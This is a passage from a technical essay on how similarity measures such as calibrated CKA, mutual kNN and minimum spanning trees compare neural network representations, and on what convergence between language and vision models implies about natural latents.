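For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a mutual kNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.014 becomes about 0.15. The shuffle breaks only the pairing between the two networks' representations of the same input. It leaves each network's representations unchanged, including their width and the shape of their point cloud. The average score after shuffling therefore cannot come from the two networks representing the same inputs similarly.

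If the researcher reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, the calibration has to include the same search. For each of the K shuffles, the researcher applies the same reordering to every layer of B, recomputes the scores for all pairs of layers, and keeps the highest. The threshold comes from these K maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best doesn't work, because the best of many calibrated scores is again inflated. Statisticians have used thresholds based on maxima to handle multiple tests since the 1990s, under the name maxT.

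With this threshold, two unrelated networks will have a calibrated score above zero at most 5% of the time. This assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which they aren't if the test set contains, say, many frames from each of a few videos. The researcher would then have to shuffle whole videos, or only frames within a video.

Calibration sets a score's zero at the level expected if the networks were unrelated. Two networks that both only separate animals from vehicles can therefore score well above zero, because shuffling destroys that agreement. Calibration also doesn't put different measures on the same scale, so a calibrated CKA of 0.2 and a calibrated mutual kNN of 0.2 need not mean equal similarity. When the chance level is high, calibration magnifies differences between scores. With a threshold of 0.89, a raw difference of 0.01 becomes 0.09. A missing trend in calibrated CKA among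 very wide networks is therefore weaker evidence than a missing trend in a measure whose chance level is near zero. Gröger and colleagues themselves describe their results as the presence or absence of evidence for convergence.

### Agreeing on neighbours and agreeing on distances

Gröger and colleagues found that the rise in similarity with model size mostly disappears when measured with calibrated CKA but survives with mutual kNN, and concluded that networks converge on local relationships. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the two measures differ in two ways. Mutual kNN uses only near neighbours rather than all pairs of inputs, and it depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on numerical values as CKA does. Either difference could explain the result.

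To separate them, You and colleagues needed a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, we start with every input on its own and go through the pairs from closest to farthest, adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. For n inputs, the tree always has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

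For items on a line, the tree joins each item to the next. In the example above, the tree for A runs dog–wolf–cat–horse–cart–car, and the tree for B runs wolf–dog–cat–horse–cart–car. They share four of their five links, for a score of 0.8. The score expected by chance is 2/n, or 0.33 for six items and about 0.002 for 1,024. The two trees are far more similar in which items they link than in how long the links are. Dog and wolf are 1 apart in A and 5 apart in B, and cart and car are 2 apart in A and 6 apart in B.

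The tree can capture how distant groups of inputs connect, which mutual kNN can miss. Suppose the inputs form two tight groups, far apart, each with more than k members. All of an item's k nearest neighbours then belong to its own group, so mutual kNN contains no information about how the groups connect, but the tree must include a link between them.

But the tree reflects less of the global structure than this suggests. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Each link can do this for at most two items, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. In the example of the two groups, only one link crosses the gap, and a disagreement about that link would hardly change the score. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not be long. High agreement on trees is therefore only modest evidence of agreement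 about the large-scale arrangement of the inputs.

To test agreement on distances, You and colleagues keep the same neighbours and links but give each shared one a weight between 0 and 1. They first divide all the distances in each network by a typical large distance, so that overall scale does not matter. If a shared link then has length a in one network and b in the other, its weight is

weight = (smaller of a and b / larger of a and b)^(1/τ)

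where the researcher chooses τ to set how strict the test is. If one length is 10% shorter than the other, the link counts 0.9 at τ = 1, about 0.35 at τ = 0.1, and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. As τ shrinks, the score must fall unless the distances match exactly, so You and colleagues look instead at whether larger models still score higher than smaller ones. They report that this trend fades for both neighbours and trees as the test gets stricter. At the strictest settings, part of the fading may come from all the scores being close to zero.

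Gröger and colleagues reached a similar view of local distances using a version of CKA whose kernel falls off so sharply that only very close inputs count as similar. Almost every input counted as similar only to itself, so the raw scores were near 1 for every pair of models. Calibration reduced the scores to about zero for most pairs.

### When similarity and function come apart

Measures also differ on which networks count as similar, even with unlimited data and no chance agreement. Suppose two networks share one strong feature, with variance 9, and each has a weak feature of its own, with variance 1. Linear CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. The CCA correlations are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. If the concept we care about is the first network's weak feature, a CKA of 0.99 is no evidence that the second network has it.

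*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that many similarity measures are averages over decoding tasks. Each task assigns a random target number to every input, and the best linear readout of those targets is fitted to each network, with a penalty on large weights. The agreement between the two readouts' outputs, averaged over all possible random targets and normalised, is exactly linear CKA. The penalty on weights favours strong features, because a faint feature needs large weights to be read out. If the penalty is on the size of the output instead, faint features are no longer at a disadvantage, and the result is the form of CCA that averages squared correlations.

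Nearly all of these random targets are meaningless, whereas a person looking for a concept cares about one particular target. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the tasks on which two networks agree most and least, and the lowest agreement can be far below the average. They prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but readouts can also be similar on average when the distance is large, if the differences between the two representations are spread over many dimensions. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) similarly object that scores for whole representations describe geometry only coarsely and do not identify which features two networks share.

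One way to choose between measures is to test them where the right answer is known. Kornblith and colleagues trained copies of one network from different random starting points and checked whether each measure could match every layer to its counterpart. CKA could, unlike the CCA measures they tried. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, evaluates 24 measures with six tests on graph, language and vision models to help researchers choose one for a given kind of model. It only compares networks that handle the same kind of data, so it gives no direct guidance on comparing a language model with a vision model, the comparison that matters most for the argument from convergence.

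A deeper difficulty is that networks can compute the same function with very different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, whose output is W2 × W1 × input. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with Q × W1 and W2 with W2 × Q⁻¹ transforms the hidden representation but leaves every output unchanged. They arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They also took a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits and made its hidden activations for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels on the training set.

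Two networks can also have identical hidden representations and compute different functions, if their last layers differ. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, linear predictivity depended less on whether two networks computed the same function than on what kind of solution each had found. A representation that also carried information irrelevant to the task could predict most others well. RSA reliably tracked whether two networks computed the same function only when some constraint had forced each network to use a representation determined by its task.

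Braun and colleagues then looked for conditions that would force networks performing the same task to represent inputs similarly. In their linear networks, tolerance of noise in the weights did this, but good performance on new data and tolerance of noise in the inputs did not. A network that keeps working when its weights change slightly must have small weights and small activations, which leaves no room for arbitrary patterns unrelated to the task. The task then fixes the pattern of similarities between the network's representations of different inputs. Ordinary training also tends to favour small weights, which may partly explain why separately trained networks have similar representations. If so, their similarity depends on how they were trained as well as on what they learned to predict.

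## Would high similarity show that a uniquely recoverable latent exists?

The theorem about mediators and redundant variables concerns agents with probabilistic models, but a trained network only turns inputs into predictions. To apply the theorem to a network, we need something inside it that mediates between the observables. A layer can do this, and the network's prediction error limits how far the layer can be from a perfect mediator.

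### What a good predictor cannot leave out

Suppose a network predicts X2 from X1, and the later layers receive information about X1 only through one layer, M. We score the network by its log-loss, the average of −log2 of the probability it gave to the X2 that occurred. Even a perfect predictor has a loss of H(X2|X1), because X1 does not fully determine X2. The excess loss is the network's log-loss minus H(X2|X1).

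1. The later layers know only M, so the network's loss is at least H(X2|M).

2. M is a function of X1, so someone who already knows X1 learns nothing from M. The mediation error of M is therefore I(X1;X2|M) = H(X2|M) − H(X2|X1).

3. By the first step, this difference is at most the excess loss.

A layer of a good predictor is therefore an approximate mediator. If L' is redundant to within e_red, the theorem gives

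H(L'|M) ≤ excess loss + 2 e_red

For example, if the excess loss is 0.03 bits and each redundancy error is 0.01 bits, at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about L' remain. If L' is a yes-or-no variable, the best possible decoder of L' from M is wrong at most 2.5% of the time.

The theorem predicts that we can decode redundant variables from every good predictor, whatever its architecture. Neither latent has to be both mediating and redundant. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader pointed out that if an AI's latent mediates and a person's latent is redundant, the person could in principle estimate their own latent from the AI's without seeing the observables. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining, in which case the redundancy error e_red is large.

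This version also handles disagreement better than the two-agent version, because it uses only the true distribution of the data and counts the network's mistakes as excess loss. Suppose the million-bit channel in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* really works, and a network makes Bob's predictions. Bob's natural latent is a constant, because he is almost sure the output is noise. But his network still gives the correct output a probability of about 1 in 2^50, far more than it gives any other output, which requires carrying the whole message. Its excess loss is about 50 bits, so the bound leaves at most about 50 of the million bits uncertain.

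The bound is hard to use on a language model. At each word, the later layers also use the activity at earlier words, so M has to include a layer's activity at every position, whereas researchers usually compare a single vector. Nobody knows H(X2|X1) for human text, so a model's excess loss is also unknown. The next word alone seldom reveals whether a passage is about a dog, so X2 has to be longer for that variable to be redundant. But an excess loss of 0.01 bits per word adds up to 5 bits over a 500-word X2, which is more than the one bit a yes-or-no variable can hold.

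Even a tight bound would show only that the information is present in the layer. A layer that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it, and so would one that scrambled its input reversibly. Suppose L' is whether two neurons differ, and all four on/off combinations are equally common. The two neurons together determine L', but a linear regression on them explains none of its variance. The theorem therefore implies that a layer cannot discard L' without making the network's predictions worse, but it does not predict linear decoding or similar geometry.

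### Perfect similarity without a natural latent

Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Two networks learn to predict X2 from X1, and each stores X1 in its hidden layer as +1 or −1. Both predict as well as possible, and the linear CKA between their hidden layers is 1.

All four combinations of X1 and X2 can occur, so there is no exact natural latent. If we take X1 as the latent, it mediates perfectly, but X2 leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X1. A constant latent has an error of 0.53 bits, which is all the information the two bits share. A reader commenting on *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* posted a short proof by the AI model Claude Opus 5 that every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.47 bits.

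Latents that include some randomness reduce the total error only slightly. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen searched numerically for the best latent over pairs of bits like these in *Small steps towards proving stochastic deterministic natural*. A latent of the form they found lowers the total error here to about 0.27 bits, which is still half the information the bits share.

Other agents can make the same predictions without having X1. A network trained to predict X1 from X2 would store X2, which differs from X1 one time in ten. Another agent might explain both bits as noisy copies of a hidden bit, each with an error rate of about 5%. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* identifies this hidden bit as the simplest exact mediator. Knowing it still leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about X1.

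The first two networks match because they have the same input and the same target. Any perfect predictor of X2 from X1 must distinguish inputs that require different predictions, so all such predictors share the information about X1 needed to make those distinctions. This shared information is called a minimal sufficient statistic. It is redundant only if X2 also determines it, and we cannot find out whether X2 does by comparing two networks that both take X1 as input.

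### A natural latent with almost no similarity

Now suppose that X1 and X2 both reveal whether it is day or night and are otherwise independent. Day or night is then an exact natural latent. Two networks each store it in one neuron as +1 or −1. Each layer also stores 99 other details of the input, a different 99 in each network, all independent and with variance 1.

The layers covary only through the shared feature, so the numerator of linear CKA is 1. Each layer has 100 uncorrelated features of variance 1, so each factor in the denominator is √100 = 10. CKA is therefore 1/(10 × 10) = 0.01, although anyone could read day or night perfectly from either network. With 1,024 test inputs, the raw score would be about 0.10, but unrelated layers of this width would score about 0.09.

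If the day-or-night signal were ten times as strong in both networks, CKA would rise to 0.99, though neither network would contain any new information. The largest CCA correlation would be 1 with or without this change, but the average would be 0.01, so a researcher who reported only the average would also miss the shared feature.

### When equal predictions force similar representations

Identifiability theory asks how far a model's predictions fix what is inside it. For the last layer of many networks it has a sharp answer, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, take as their starting point. Their models turn an input x into a vector f(x) and give each possible output y a vector g(y) of the same length. The probabilities are

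p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y')) over all outputs y')

Ordinary image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 use this formula, called a softmax. GPT-2's possible outputs are about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Suppose two such models, with vectors f, g and f', g' of length d, give every output the same probability for every input.

1. Pick a reference output y0. Taking logarithms removes the denominator, so log p(y|x) − log p(y0|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)).

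2. The left side is the same for both models, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) = f'(x)·(g'(y) − g'(y0)) for every output y.

3. Choose d outputs whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y0) are linearly independent. This gives d linear equations for the d entries of f(x), and their solution has the form f(x) = A f'(x), with one matrix A for all inputs.

The third step requires what Nielsen and colleagues call diversity: outputs and inputs varied enough for their vectors to span the whole space. The matrix A is then invertible, so linear probes can recover the same variables from both models. CKA can still be low, because A may stretch some directions far more than others.

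But the proof holds wherever the probabilities come from. Two networks that exactly reproduced an arbitrary table of probabilities would also have linearly related last layers. This kind of similarity follows from equal predictions alone, so it is not evidence that the data have a natural latent.

The theorem also identifies f(x), a function of the input, rather than a hidden cause behind the input. The two can differ even in simple models. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, studies factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few unobserved factors and can be treated as a very small generative network. The values of the factors remain partly indeterminate even when we know the number of factors and have ruled out rotating them into one another.

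### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, so we need to know whether networks with nearly equal predictions must have closely related representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that they need not, however small the KL divergence between the predictions.

1. Arrange the output vectors like numbers on a clock face, all of the same length. Place each input so that it points most nearly towards its correct label.

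2. Make a second model by shuffling the labels around the clock. Move each input along with its label, keeping its length and its angle to the label.

3. Lengthen all the output vectors in both models. Each model becomes almost certain of the correct label for every input, so the KL divergence between them falls towards zero. The inputs do not move.

An invertible linear map can stretch or reflect the clock, but it cannot change which labels are neighbours, so if the shuffle changed that, no linear map takes one arrangement to the other. In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation between the two models stayed at or below 0.001.

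The models still differ in how they rank the wrong labels. After "truck", one may give the highest probability to "ship" and the other to "horse". KL divergence weights each difference by the label's probability, so it is close to zero once both models are confident. Nielsen and colleagues expect the same in language models, because often only a few next words are plausible.

A small KL divergence still guarantees recoverability. The excess loss is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the network's, and when it is small, the layer must contain every redundant variable. In the shuffled pair, anyone can decode the correct label from either model, but no single linear map translates both the probe for "truck" and the probes for the rest of the labels from one model to the other.

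Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, with a two-dimensional representation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average CCA correlation of only 0.55.

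This experiment does not test the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was large, about 1.1. It shows that models that perform equally well can differ in their predictions as well as their representations. The use of only two dimensions also matters, because in nine or more, ten label vectors can all be equally far apart, and any shuffle of them is then a rotation or reflection. A language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be equally far apart.

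Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models' predictions under which closeness does imply similarity. It compares log-probabilities, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. For each label, they divide its log-probability in each model by how much the label's log-odds against the reference label vary across inputs. They then measure how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs. They repeat this with inputs and labels exchanged, and the distance is essentially the largest of these variations.

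If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1 and in suitable linear coordinates, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was 1.55, but the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25 for d = 2, or below 0.0005 for d = 1,000. The bound is loose, however, and dissimilarity in the paper's experiments grew more slowly than it allows.

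In another experiment, small networks classified points in a plane by their angle. Wider networks were closer to one another by this distance and had more similar representations. So similarity can increase with size even when the task and the data stay the same.

### How far should similarity shift our beliefs?

Similarity is therefore neither proof of a natural latent nor a requirement for one, but it could still be evidence. Let N be the hypothesis that some latent over the observables satisfies both conditions with errors well below those of a constant or a copy, and let S be the similarity that researchers observe. Bayes' rule gives

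odds of N after seeing S = odds of N before × P(S|N) / P(S|not N)

Suppose N starts at even odds and S has probability 0.9 if N is true. If S has probability 0.6 when N is false, observing S raises the probability of N to only 60%. If S has probability 0.05 when N is false, observing S raises it to about 95%. Most people who argue from convergence discuss why natural latents would lead to similarity, which concerns the probability of S if N is true, but the probability of S if N is false matters at least as much.

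For two networks with the same inputs and targets, P(S|not N) is high. The noisy bit and the softmax theorem both give examples of similarity without a natural latent. Training can also contribute to similarity. Ziyin and Chuang studied deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps on random samples of data. They proved that two such networks with different widths, depths and training data end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss do not have this property, so it comes from the training method. Their proof also suggests at least six ways the result could fail, and practical networks are not linear. Even so, it is a clear case of similarity caused by something other than the structure of the world.

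The comparison is more informative when the networks see different observables. Suppose one network sees only a photograph, X1, and another sees only its caption, X2. If we can read the same variable from both networks, and the two readings agree on nearly every pair, then each observable alone nearly determines that variable, which is the redundancy condition. The agreement therefore measures redundancy directly, at least for the kind of pairs tested. It does not test mediation, because the photograph and the caption may share much else. Shared training data and the choice of test pairs can also raise P(S|not N), even for networks of different kinds.

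A similarity score for whole representations is also weak evidence about whether any particular concept is uniquely recoverable, since even a perfectly shared concept, like day or night in the example above, may barely affect the score. To find out whether "consent" is redundant over some observables, we would need to measure how well each observable predicts it.

### Measuring mediation and redundancy directly

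Suppose X1 is the first half of a newspaper article, X2 is the second half, and the candidate latent L is the article's topic. A researcher can estimate the redundancy errors by training one classifier to predict the topic from the first half and another to predict it from the second. Apart from sampling error, a classifier's average log-loss cannot be lower than the conditional entropy, so each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding redundancy error.

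Mediation is harder to measure. The researcher trains one model to predict the second half from the topic alone, and another to predict it from both the topic and the first half. The difference between their losses estimates I(X1;X2|L). If the second model is weak, it will miss connections between the halves, and the topic will seem to mediate better than it does.

The topic would probably pass the first test but fail the second, because the halves also share names, places and style. It would then not be a natural latent, but any model that predicts the second half well from the first would still have to encode it. Redundancy is therefore the more important condition to test for someone who only wants to find a human concept inside an AI model.

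The errors also constrain one another. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives a rule that holds for any latent and any two observables:

I(L;X1|X2) + I(L;X2|X1) = I(L;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|L)

The left side is the total redundancy error in the looser form. For the noisy bit with L = X1, it is 0.47 bits, and the right side is 1 − 0.53 + 0. Researchers can use the rule to check errors they have estimated separately. It also simplifies the search for a latent. If L is a function of the observables and we fix its entropy, the first two terms on the right stay constant, so reducing the total redundancy error reduces the mediation error by the same amount. We can reduce both by maximising I(L;X1) + I(L;X2). *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* recommends this approach because it is probably easier to compute than the two conditions.

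These methods need either a candidate latent or a search for one. In *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) construct a candidate from the distribution of the observables alone. They replace all the observables at once, drawing each new value from that observable's distribution given the original values of the others, and use the new values as the latent. With three batches of 500 rolls of a biased die, they would replace the first batch by drawing a bias that fits the other 1,000 rolls and then generating 500 new rolls with it. The new batch keeps the information about the bias that all three batches share, but not the noise in the original rolls.

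This candidate is provably never much worse than the best latent available. If some latent over three or more observables has mediation error e_med and looser redundancy error e_red, the candidate's errors are at most 9 e_med + 7 e_red. Large errors for the candidate therefore rule out any very good natural latent.

The method was tested on simulated data with a known answer, consisting of 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The candidate had a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a redundancy error of 2.13 bits, almost the same as for the true quantity. By the bound, any exact mediator in this system has a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits. A researcher could apply the method to a trained network by having the network fill in missing passages of text or parts of an image. This would measure the latents of the network's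 own model of the data.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests another test, which doesn't require constructing a latent. A researcher would search datasets for three variables where each mediates between the other two, because any one of them is then an approximate natural latent over the other two. Three unrelated variables also pass this test, so the researcher would have to check that the variables share a substantial amount of information.

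Two further methods, from work on data compression, estimate shared information instead of giving an overall similarity score. In *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2023) train a network to separate what two observables share from what is unique to each, using only samples. This estimates how much information satisfies redundancy. In *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) train a system with three channels, one for information that several computer vision tasks share and two for information specific to a task. Neither method was designed to find human concepts.

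The theory also makes a prediction that researchers could test on trained networks. Two observables may share some features of an object, such as its shape, colour or position, more strongly than others. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* predicts that, as the observables move further apart, the best shared latent loses whole features one at a time, starting with the most weakly shared, rather than blurring them all gradually. In July 2026, the post still listed learned representations as a place to test this prediction.

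## How far do separately trained networks converge?

The best-known evidence about trained networks is similarity scores rather than direct tests of mediation and redundancy. Much of it comes from a dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Several groups have repeated the main comparison behind the hypothesis with other measures, more data and newer models, and they disagree about what converges.

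### The 2024 comparisons

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 78 vision models. They tested each model on 19 image classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's score. They measured how similar the models' representations were using mutual kNN, with k = 10, on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more.

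This trend may partly reflect training data. Forty-nine of the 78 models were small networks of one design, each trained on a different set of images, and many of those sets were synthetic. The models trained only on synthetic images probably solved few tasks. They were also trained on very different images, so we would expect them to differ whether or not ability causes convergence.

The comparison between language models and vision models drew the most attention. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model. For each pair, they counted how many of the picture's ten nearest pictures had captions among the caption's ten nearest captions. They tried every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Scores rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text.

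The highest scores were only about 0.16, meaning that the two models had on average about 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours in common, roughly 16 times chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was mostly noise or a sign of major differences. They also granted that their theoretical argument holds strictly only if a picture and its caption contain the same information. Otherwise, they suggested, the amount of shared information would limit the similarity, and this limit "might or might not be practically important". In a preliminary test, longer captions raised the scores.

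Later measurements make the score of 0.16 easier to interpret. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) used the same Wikipedia pictures and found a peak score of 0.14 between a recent language model and a recent vision model. Two vision models reached 0.54 and two language models about 0.5, so a realistic maximum on these data is closer to 0.5 than to 1. On two datasets with cleaner captions, the best pairs of language and vision models scored above 0.3.

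That score was higher than the one Herbst and colleagues found between the image and text encoders of CLIP, which were trained together to match images with captions. Mutual kNN therefore doesn't simply measure how well two systems can match pictures to text. A system can put each caption near its own picture while arranging the captions among themselves differently from the pictures.

### What survived calibration

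Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). They calibrated the scores, accounting for the search for the best pair of layers. For each measure, they then calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language models' ranking by ability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
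| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that only neighbourhoods converge, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They said it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one, because two representations with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours. Comparing language models with video models gave similar results, but similarity stayed low for small video models however good the language model was.

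The finding is about convergence and doesn't rule out similarity, since every pair of models can score well above chance without scores rising with ability. When another group described the same Wikipedia pictures with longer captions, calibrated CKA between language and vision models was between about 0.66 and 0.82, so the networks' overall geometry can be quite similar.

It is also unclear whether the trend in CKA really disappears. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes its loss at least partly to how calibration handles layers. CKA's chance level varies by layer, and the threshold for a maximum over layers tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer with the best real score.

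For example, suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.40 and its highest chance level in any layer is 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.33. A larger model has a best score of 0.45, but one of its other layers has a chance level of 0.30. Its calibrated score is (0.45 − 0.30)/0.70, or 0.21. The larger model now looks less similar, although calibrating only its best-scoring layer would give 0.39 if that layer had a chance level of 0.10.

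Shi and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in the original LLaMA models, where calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend with language-model size. Calibrating the maximum is still a valid test of whether two networks share anything, but it is a poor way to compare how much different pairs share, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

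Mutual kNN avoids this problem because every layer has the same chance level. Huh and colleagues chose it after they found only a very weak trend with CKA. They argued that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### Fifteen million items

In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and many of them are not very close. For a picture of a car, for instance, the set may contain few other cars. Two models can then agree on its neighbours just because the set contains no closer matches.

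*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searching for their neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures, after removing duplicates. The vision model was DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, and the language model was OpenLLaMA. Mutual kNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

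A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance, because the score expected by chance falls as the set grows. Koepke and colleagues reply that agreement can be far above chance and still be low. Identical representations would agree on all neighbours in a set of any size, whereas these two models agree on fewer than one in a hundred.

The decline also appeared with larger models, with other families of models, and when the best layers were chosen again for each set size. New captions of about 500 words, written by an AI model for a million of the pictures, raised the scores but did not stop the decline, so poor captions were not the main cause. Text paired with video or audio showed the same pattern in sets of up to 100,000 items.

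Scores stayed much higher for two models of the same kind. With k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on about 60% of nearest neighbours at every set size, and two DINOv2 models on 35% to 45%. A large set therefore doesn't force the score towards zero. But two vision models receive the same picture, while a caption and a picture contain different information. We therefore can't tell from this control whether language and vision models organise the same information differently or have different information.

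When k grew with the set, staying at 1% of the items (150,000 neighbours out of 15 million), agreement stayed about the same. The representations in language and vision models therefore match on which items are broadly alike, but not on which are most alike. In an illustration by Koepke and colleagues, a vision model's nearest match for a car is another car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

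Shi and colleagues object that the decline is at least partly an effect of scale. If k stays at ten while the set grows, the measure compares smaller and smaller distances. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, so the two groups mostly differ over what to call the result. Shi and colleagues also conjecture that such a score should fall to zero if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together, as a language model would place the nearly identical captions of two different photographs.

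Another experiment by Koepke and colleagues shows that mutual kNN can fall sharply even when two models' overall agreement hardly changes. They took a set of captions, each with one image, and added more generated images for every caption. Mutual kNN with k = 10 dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA, which measures overall agreement, stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. Mutual kNN dropped because an image's nearest neighbours were now the other images made for the same caption, whereas the caption's nearest neighbours were still captions for other things. Koepke and colleagues accept this as a limitation of mutual kNN.

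### Does similarity still rise in newer models?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that better language models will be more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this by fitting a line relating ability to similarity to vision models on 19 language models from the original study, then using it to predict the similarity of 36 newer ones. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every new model the new models' average, and negative for worse ones.

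The line partly held for ability measured by text prediction (R² of 0.49) or common-sense sentence completion (0.30). It failed on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, where R² ranged from −0.58 for science questions to −1.75 for school mathematics. The newer models seemed to level off. Training after the initial text-prediction stage did not cause this, because newer models without such training also departed from the line.

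A negative R² doesn't prove that a trend has stopped, because R² could also be negative if similarity still rose with ability but every new model fell a little below the line. Herbst and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between ability and similarity in 21 language models. On the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, similarity had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. On DOCCI, a set of photographs with careful descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66 with MMLU and 0.73 with a test of science questions. Shortening the descriptions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation with MMLU only to 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Scores on school mathematics had no significant correlation with similarity.

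These results can both be right. The 21 models include old and weak ones, which could produce a positive correlation even if similarity has levelled off among the strongest models. Herbst and colleagues also used sets of 1,024 items with k = 10, so they measured agreement on broad groupings. In Koepke and colleagues' data, with a million items, similarity rose with ability when k was 1% of the set but not when k was 10. Both groups needed access to the models' internal activity and tested models with downloadable weights, so we don't know whether similarity has risen further in the most capable systems.

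The training method can raise similarity too, not just ability. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text model to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene. The model has 109 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and its similarity score with DINOv2 was 0.184 on the original Wikipedia pictures. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. On the same collection of text, a model trained this way needed 21.6 million samples to reach a similarity that ordinary next-word prediction reached with 900 million.

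The small model is far less capable than the large one in most respects, so similarity to vision models is not a general measure of how well a system models the world. Balestriero and LeCun attribute the result to what the training teaches a model to ignore. Two descriptions of the same scene differ in wording. Next-word prediction rewards a model for tracking wording and style, which are not present in a picture of the scene.

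### Do relations converge while distances do not?

A study by You, Jang and colleagues used the same 204 pairs of models as Gröger and colleagues to test whether convergence is confined to neighbours. Alongside mutual kNN, they compared minimum spanning trees, which link all the inputs. Both scores were above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They concluded that networks converge on both local and global relations between inputs.

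The tree results add little to the neighbour results. In Shi and colleagues' pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the links that two trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The trees also shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but this agreement showed no established trend with size. Most of the apparent global convergence was therefore agreement on nearest neighbours, which also explains why the tree and neighbour scores were so closely correlated.

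You and colleagues then weighted each shared neighbour or link by how closely its lengths matched, using a test that gets stricter as τ falls.

| τ | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

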